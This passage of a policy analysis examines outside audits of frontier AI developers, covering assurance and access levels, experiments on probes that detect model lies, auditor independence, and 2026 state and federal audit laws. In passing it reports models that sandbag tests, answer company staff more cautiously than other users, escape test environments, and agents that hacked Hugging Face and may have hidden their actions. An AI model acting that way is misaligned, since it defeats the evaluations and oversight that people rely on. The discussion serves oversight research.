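| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

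Suppose Tarn claims that its new model cannot give a novice meaningful help with making a biological weapon.

At AAL-1, auditors would spend a few weeks questioning the model with its safety filters switched off. They could conclude that they had found no evidence of meaningful help in that time. But they would have only Tarn's word that customers will get the same model, and they might have missed the prompts that elicit such help.

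At AAL-2, auditors would rerun a sample of Tarn's own biology tests and check whether Tarn had reported only the favourable results. They would use the model's internal signals to look for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). They would also compare a statistical signature of the model they tested with that of the model on sale, and interview the people who approved the release. These checks should catch carelessness and cherry-picking, but they would probably miss a second model that Tarn was determined to hide.

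Hiding one would be much harder at AAL-3, because auditors would compare Tarn's computing records with the training runs it had disclosed. They could also retrain copies of each model to bring out hidden abilities. At AAL-4, auditors would assume that Tarn had the money and motive to cheat. They would test chips for tampering and use several teams independent of one another. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 for purposes such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

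Much of the added confidence at the top two levels is confidence that Tarn is hiding nothing. Deeper access also improves the biology tests, but it doesn't establish how a laboratory test score translates into what a novice could do at home.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In January, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if serious investment began soon. For a large developer, cost seems a weak objection to the lower levels. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost Tarn as much as one maximum fine under SB 53.

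### Models, records, time and people

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for access alone, to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box | Grey-box, including retraining on the evaluator's own data | White-box, including full control over how retraining works |
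| Training data | Topics that the company included or left out | Share of the data with possible dangerous uses | Detailed breakdown, selection methods and controlled searches |
| Company's own tests | Brief statements about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list | Measured performance of filters and monitors | Direct access to the filters |
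| Might suit | A minor update | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability |

Charnock and colleagues count access to chains of thought and to model versions without refusal training as black-box access, since the evaluator still sees only text. Because the label covers so much, an audit report should list exactly what the auditor had access to.

Records help an auditor interpret what the model does. If Tarn's model fails to answer a question about a pathogen, the system prompt may show that Tarn told it not to. Full transcripts of Tarn's own tests would tell an auditor more than a brief assurance about the results, but the assurance is much easier for the company to give. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, and METR had to take this on trust.

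The length of an evaluation matters as much as the depth of access. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European code recommends 20 business days. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluators might learn less from three days with every internal signal of Tarn's model than from a month with its outputs. But during a long evaluation, Tarn may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one they tested.

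Deeper access also creates security risks. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can work out some details of its size and design. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, having evaluators work on site, or giving them accounts that expire. Brundage and colleagues describe how OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried out a secure computing environment that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests. So far the trials have covered only small systems not in commercial use.

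Some auditors think access to people matters most. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo says that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because "these auditors need access to people, primarily". He is surely exaggerating, but an engineer can quickly explain which documents matter.

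### Experiments on access, data and computing

Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how deeply a probe could access a model, how many queries or transcripts the probe had, and how many parameters it contained. They used the parameter count as their measure of the auditor's computing capacity. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

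The results appear as level curves, like contour lines on a map. Each curve joins the combinations of resources that produce an equally good audit. If a curve slopes, the auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. If it runs parallel to the axis for queries, extra queries don't improve the audit. An auditor whom Tarn had refused access to its model's internals could use such a curve to see how many more queries to ask for, or that no number would be enough.

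The first task was to estimate fairness gaps. A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, so a lending model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of another has a gap of 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with gaps of many sizes, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

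This makes sense because a fairness gap is a fact about outputs. But the benefit of larger probes may not carry over to real audits, because a human auditor can subtract one average from another, while a probe must be trained on examples to do something similar.

The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who receives one input but reports the model's response to another. They chose the substitute input to reverse the answer while keeping the confidence similar. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

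With only the classifier's final answer, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, so more data could not replace access. On average, adding the raw score behind the answer raised the probe's score by 0.08. Access to the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output, added a further 0.06 for the layer closest to the output, almost nothing for the middle layer, and 0.05 for the layer closest to the input. That last layer probably helps because it retains more information about the input. Together, these gains raised the average score to only about 0.69, so the probe's results were often inconclusive even with full access. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, more data made little difference, and larger probes rarely helped.

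For the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). The transcripts came from an existing collection in which a user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt instructs the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

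| Average AUROC across the four models | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Hidden layer closest to the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the lack of access to hidden layers. Each additional layer raised the score by 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. Behind these averages, the models differed greatly. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. A regulator who based an access rule on Gemma's results could badly underestimate how much access an auditor of Mistral needs.

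The researchers then tested the same probes on three kinds of lie absent from the training data. In the first, the model denies knowing something when the user states a harmful purpose. In the second, also under pressure to avoid harm, it picks a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the second kind of lie, probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made scores slightly worse. The probes may have learned to detect that a model has been told to lie, rather than that it is lying.

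This failure matters more for frontier audits than any of the high scores, because someone auditing Tarn for deception would not know in advance what form the deception might take. A detector that scores 0.99 on familiar examples could falsely reassure them.

There are other reasons not to apply the numbers directly. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs and three hidden layers. The language models were real, but the researchers tested them on one objective with benchmark data and knew which replies were lies, which an auditor seldom knows. "Access" meant reading internal signals, so the experiments do not measure the value of retraining a model, removing its refusals or interviewing staff. The published level curves also use whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, and a real auditor could not identify that run. On the other hand, a better probe might achieve more with the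 same resources.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing together for each thing an audit is supposed to find out. This recommendation is more convincing than the numbers behind it. A law that required only white-box access would give an auditor of fairness gaps far more access than necessary, and it might still leave an auditor of deception without enough examples.

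### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still have reasons to go easy on a company. The forum post *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* cites Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while also consulting for it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit firms to keep audits strictly separate from consulting and to avoid depending on any one client.

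Other professions often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers, all paying the same, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, but only six companies signed the September accord. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors will need other kinds of work. Such a limit would not have solved the problem at Enron, which supplied only a small fraction of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue.

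Everyone seems to agree that an auditor's fee should not depend on the result. That rule does little to reduce the pressure to please the developer on an auditor who wants to be hired again next year, or on an unpaid evaluator who needs access to the next model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations, which makes them more vulnerable to this pressure.

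Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding for audits, including insurers, large customers, an industry levy and a regulator-run fund. They think insurers deserve particular attention because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer's losses are capped by the policy limit, so the insurer has less reason to care about a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed it. A levy or public fund would better separate the auditor's pay from the developer being audited, as long as someone other than the developer also chose the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. There is little evidence yet on which arrangement works best.

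Personal ties are harder to regulate. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published a standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks, among other things, that no frontier company own or govern the organisations that evaluate it, or do other significant business with them.

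Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 overlooks recent jobs, past consulting, pending job offers, and donors' stakes in AI companies. He imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation group, then receives a lucrative job offer from her while evaluating the company. These are real gaps, and a rule about job offers would be easy to write. Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations clearly captured, because a gap in the rules shows only that bias could go unnoticed.

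Strict rules would also exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety evaluation organisations employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI, and many experts own shares in AI companies. They suggest waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. If long waits would leave too few experts, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company.

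Rotation involves a similar trade-off. In the United States, the partner who leads a public company's audit must step down after five years, so that familiarity doesn't make them lenient. But an AAL-3 audit depends on a lead auditor who has spent years learning how the company works, and each replacement adds another person who knows its secrets. Replacing only the lead auditor would preserve more of that knowledge than replacing the firm, but the firm would still want to keep the client.

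Legal liability could make auditors more careful or more timid. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, because an auditor's fee is tiny compared with the damage a frontier model could do. Auditors might also fear that a company would sue them over a critical report. *Independent Evaluations*, by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, records one commenter's view that auditors who could be liable for false assurance should stick as closely as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would protect auditors, but some of the most important questions about a frontier model can't be answered yes or no. A better rule would hold auditors responsible for doing the work they said they did, but protect them when an honest judgement turns out to be wrong.

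Someone also has to check the auditors. After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects public companies' auditors and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also cite Boeing as a warning, because it came to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. State legislators wrote some independence rules into law later in 2026.

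### Whether anyone can certify safety

Suppose Tarn's auditor has full access and no conflicts of interest. Critics object that the auditor still could not certify the model as safe, because the science of testing is too weak. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, call current evaluation practices "strikingly thin" and complain that fixed benchmarks and short tests reveal little about how systems perform in the real world. (Ho is also one of the authors of the access experiments.)

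Models can also react to being tested. Krywko reports that in August the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said of the problem, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not expect scrutiny, but Steinhardt says random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

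These are good reasons for an auditor to refuse to certify that a model is safe. A certificate might even do harm, because people tend to read more into it than the auditor meant. Financial auditors have long struggled with the public's belief that a clean audit rules out fraud.

But auditors can establish many useful facts without a reliable test of safety. They can find out whether Tarn ran the tests it promised, on which version of the model, and whether it left out bad results. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses financial auditing as a model for checking how well an organisation governs its algorithms. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has assessors interview the people responsible for each stage of a system's life, then rate both the process and the results. Months after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, outsiders were still arguing about whether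 the company had assessed it for loss of control. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could quickly have found out.

Audits can also become a formality. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of automated hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The Ada Lovelace Institute found only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. The law required employers to make the audit results available to job candidates, but not to stop using a biased tool.

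A process audit is also only as demanding as the company's own promises, a weakness it shares with SB 53. Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulations contain few detailed standards that an auditor could use instead. For now, an auditor could report separately on whether Tarn followed its own plan, whether the plan was good enough, and how much the available tests can show. The auditor could be quite confident about the first question even without being confident about the other two.

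## July–December 2026: Illinois, California and Congress turn to outside audits

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Two months later California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits nationwide and add a tougher review for the largest companies, but would override most of the state rules.

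### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois's law, SB 315, is largely California's SB 53 with an audit requirement added. Where California and New York differ, Illinois legislators generally took the stricter version, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). They kept California's whistleblower protections and New York's $3 million maximum penalty for repeat violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits are not due until a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

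The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Illinois does not license auditors, so Tarn, the imaginary developer, would choose its own auditor and make the initial judgment of whether it was competent.

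Tarn must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Those restrictions protect secrets, but they would make it hard for an auditor to defend a disputed finding months later. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models, so an auditor who wanted either would have to argue that "materials" covers them.

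The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, with an explanation of any material deviation and advice on how to comply better
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the staff involved and any conflicts of interest

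The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, Tarn must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Tarn must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper finds no provision that gives officials an explicit right to see the unredacted report. They could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but in ordinary supervision they will read the copy Tarn has redacted.

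The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practice. For the public, exposing those gaps is the main reason to have an audit. Cooley also advises companies to review how legal privilege applies to the audit process. A broad claim of privilege could keep some of the most revealing documents from the auditor.

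### How an unsafe model could pass

Suppose Tarn's framework calls a model dangerous if at least 60% of novices can complete a difficult step in making a pathogen with the model's help, in a safe laboratory exercise. Tarn recruits 200 novices. Fifteen of the 100 who have only a search engine succeed, compared with 45 of the 100 who have the model. The model has tripled the success rate, but 45% is below 60%, so Tarn releases it without extra safeguards and reports the result accurately.

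The auditor confirms that Tarn has a framework on every required topic, ran the exercise as described, had a senior officer review the result and published a truthful summary, so Tarn passes. SB 315 requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses but lets it choose them. The auditor's recommendations are supposed to be about compliance, so it would take a bold auditor to criticise the 60% figure, and the act doesn't require it.

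The audit would be much more useful if Tarn had run the exercise twice, got 65% the first time and reported only the second result. An auditor with the test records would probably find the unreported result, which outsiders could never discover by comparing public documents.

Audits also give companies another reason to write vague frameworks. The 2025 committee version of California's SB 53 would have required auditors to report any passage too unclear to judge, but Illinois did not adopt that safeguard.

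Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but barely exist for frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly faults a federal blueprint hosted on OpenAI's website for relying on audit and risk-evaluation methods "that do not yet exist". The lack of established methods is a bigger problem for judging how dangerous a model is than for checking compliance.

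### California regulates auditors first

California's legislature had tried several times to require AI audits, in bills on frontier models, health care and companion chatbots. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, replied that the auditing field was "virtually non-existent". Their letter, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), asked for professional standards, certification and consequences for misconduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules for auditors. Two laws of 9 September 2026 try to set such rules.

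California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. An applicant must show its qualifications and propose its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risk, employs enough experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. IVOs may charge those companies market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

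The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Europe's experience suggests that it will matter a lot whether all participants see the same drafts. The statute doesn't specify how many people from each side will take part or require the agency to publish minutes.

SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO. It also does not require IVOs to publish their verdicts. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, but the report covers the IVO's methods, funding and governance, not its findings.

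The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that checked Tarn's compliance with SB 53 would have to register, but biologists who only tested what Tarn's model could do probably would not.

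AB 1405 is stricter about conflicts of interest than Illinois's law. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, so it could not design Tarn's safety controls and then audit them. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at Tarn in whatever the audit covers. Nobody may negotiate for a job with Tarn while auditing it, which closes a gap that Bak-Coleman had found in the evaluators' own standard. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not. An auditor could start work at Tarn the day after finishing the report, and the hope of a job there could influence the audit even if nobody mentioned it.

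To register, auditors describe their services and methods, and the state publishes the descriptions with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The main sanction is removal from the registry. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's existing rules, which set strong standards for independence but were not written with dangerous AI capabilities in mind.

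It makes sense to set standards for a profession before making companies depend on it, but few people will build an auditing firm without customers, as the same Assembly committee argued in 2025 when it wanted mandatory audits. Illinois may now provide those customers. Its first audits are due on the same day as California's deadline for IVO criteria, so firms that want the Illinois work will have to prepare before California has finished its rules.

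### From a legal shield to a piece of evidence

Under the first AI version of SB 813, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence to defeat the claim. Legislators then replaced this with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

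Legal protection would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer. Without such a benefit, a developer might see little point in paying for a review that could go badly. Legal protection would also have let private certifiers update their requirements faster than a legislature can, and the courts would have given those requirements some force.

But this incentive would have made it harder for injured people to prove their claims. The evidence of carelessness is mostly in the developer's files, and the presumption would have required claimants to overcome an official certificate as well. Certifiers would also have competed for developers' business, and a developer would have received the same protection from the most lenient certifier as from the strictest, unless the Attorney General kept standards high. If tests cannot yet show that a model is safe, passing one is weak evidence of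 reasonable care.

By January 2026 the bill proposed a state commission instead, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The liability protection was gone. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so an audit can help either the developer or the person suing, depending on what it finds. This seems fairer, though a company that expects a bad audit now has a reason not to commission one.

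The final law also omits the commission, which would have written two tiers of standards, one for legal compliance and one for systems that went well beyond it. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, transport, finance and every other field. TechNet complained that a Californian definition of exceptional safety would add to a patchwork of state rules. The law instead leaves the agency to identify existing standards, which answers much of the Chamber's objection. It also means two IVOs could assess the same model against different ideas of adequate safety.

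### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the act turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license IVOs.

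The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds duties as companies grow, based on both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published framework, annual compliance audit, registration, summaries of internal risk |
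| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Counting spending is a good way to find companies that have raised billions but sell little. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion over three years would be exempt from the states' heavier duties but not the federal ones. Conversely, if Tarn earned $600 million last year but had spent only $900 million on AI in three years, the states would treat it as a large developer and the federal government would not.

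The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. That restriction is hard to defend for compute, since developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Officials could not lower the compute threshold to cover such models.

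The compliance audit often matches Illinois's word for word, but the federal auditor could also see "records, personnel, systems". The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and these could address thresholds like Tarn's 60%. The definition of an incident is also broader. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the definition's four triggers require no actual harm, and that loss of control seems to include a model's escape from a test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach, which California's rules did not cover.

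### Continuing assessment, and a test of benefits against risks

A very large developer would choose a licensed IVO and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months, covering the company's internal use of models as well as its products. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not negotiate the text before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the proposed fixes were enough. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within a week.

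The IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced risk enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill gives no formula, but a simple reading is:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × damage from catastrophe

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1-in-200 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the model passes. It would keep passing until the chance reached 1 in 50.

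This is a higher standard than a compliance audit, but it does not demand zero risk, which no useful technology could achieve. The test still has a serious flaw. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 2,000, preventing $4.5 billion in expected damage. The model already passes without it. A better test would also require the developer to have taken every safeguard worth its cost.

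The estimates are another problem. If the true chance were 1 in 20, the expected damage would be $50 billion and the model would fail badly, but today's tests can't reliably distinguish 1 in 20 from 1 in 200. The developer would probably supply most of the forecasts of benefits, and it has a strong incentive to be optimistic. The test also doesn't account for whether the people who gain are the ones in danger.

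The bill would shield the IVO, not the developer, from lawsuits over a catastrophe. People could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Immunity would remove the fear of liability that, as Brundage and colleagues worried, could keep auditors away from the most dangerous systems. It would also remove one reason to be careful, and the bill relies on licensing instead. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended adequate fixes and been ignored. Losing its whole business might worry a small firm more than a lawsuit would, if officials actually used the power.

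### Emergency orders

If an IVO found that a model's inadequate protection posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

A first, provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. A court could overturn a final order, but a developer could not normally challenge a provisional one in court until a final order replaced it. Each violation would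 carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations could bring ten years in prison.

The short time limits should discourage the government from leaving a temporary ban in place through inertia. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, with redactions, and notify Congress of every order within three days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might have prevented export controls like those placed on two Anthropic models in June, although officials could try to cite a different reason.

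Short of an emergency, the bill is surprisingly weak. A company that refused to hire an IVO, denied it access or misled the government would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but the bill sets no penalty for receiving a bad assessment. A very large developer could publish its IVO's finding that a model's risks outweighed its benefits, say what it planned to do about this, and keep selling the model. Publicity would put pressure on the developer, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment.

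| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is under review | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Companies that choose to be | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Standard | The act's framework and disclosure duties | State law, or methods that the IVO proposes | The developer's framework | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
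| Reviewer | A third party the developer hires | A registered auditor or designated IVO | A third party the developer hires | A federally licensed IVO the developer hires |
| Who sees the result | Public and officials, redacted | The client | Public, redacted; clauses conflict on whether the Under Secretary gets the full text | Under Secretary, in full; public, redacted |
| After a failure | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for the underlying violation | No automatic consequence; courts may consider an audit | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Recommended corrections; an emergency order if danger is imminent |

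### The dispute over preemption

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The bill also targets existing laws, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, which names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still enforce general laws, such as the ones California is using to sue OpenAI, and they could protect children and set rules for their own purchases. California's auditor laws would probably survive too, since they put no duties on developers.

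Obernolte argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". TechNet had raised the underlying concern about SB 813, pointing to a separate IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. A company that had to satisfy several verification schemes with incompatible methods would spend money on paperwork without making anyone safer. A national law could also draw on federal expertise in weapons and intelligence that state emergency offices lack.

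So far, though, the three state laws are fairly similar. DLA Piper describes them as an emerging de facto national standard, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that several duties in the June draft closely matched theirs. Illinois's SB 315 also lets the state accept compliance with a federal law in place of compliance with the act, if the federal law is at least as demanding, including on audits.

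State officials also argue that they acted when Congress did not. A press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, says Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes Governor JB Pritzker calling Illinois a "national leader" on guardrails. The Trump administration strongly opposes any state law that regulates AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act's audit clause is some evidence for the states' argument, because its sponsors took so much of the wording from Illinois. Preemption would stop other states from trying something that Congress might later want to copy.

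Two gaps in the bill strengthen the case against it as written. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply at once, but developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. SB 53's framework duty could therefore lapse before the federal one began. And if Tarn had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years, federal law would not require it to have a framework, and no state could require one either. Congress could fix both problems by delaying preemption until the federal duties applied and limiting it to developers subject to them.

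The bill still leaves states a role in enforcement, though only the federal government could change the rules. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and assessment reports, and could sue for the federal penalties. Because fines would accumulate daily, attorneys general could seek far more than they can now.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, according to the California committee, so not all leading developers regard state audits as unworkable. They give up little by supporting a compliance audit that is more than a year away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes considerably further in a June essay quoted by the committee. He calls for mandatory third-party tests of cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, and wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail. The FRONTIER Act would not require such tests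 before release.

Civil society groups are also divided. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the first federal blueprint for independent verification. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, but it has spent years promoting the IVO model and has an obvious interest in its adoption. Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected that if SB 53 were copied into federal law, enforcement would depend on journalists and whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act's audits partly answer that objection, but the bill has no whistleblower protections of its own.

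The House referred the bill to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by 9 September. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber since. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

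## August–December 2026: Evaluators inside the companies and the dispute over publication

In late July OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to investigate how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. No law required this, as Platformer points out. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and negotiations over what those evaluators could publish ran into October. OpenAI began a pilot with four organisations in November, on narrower terms than its chief executive had promised.

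### Six days at OpenAI's offices

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself encouraged the misbehaviour.

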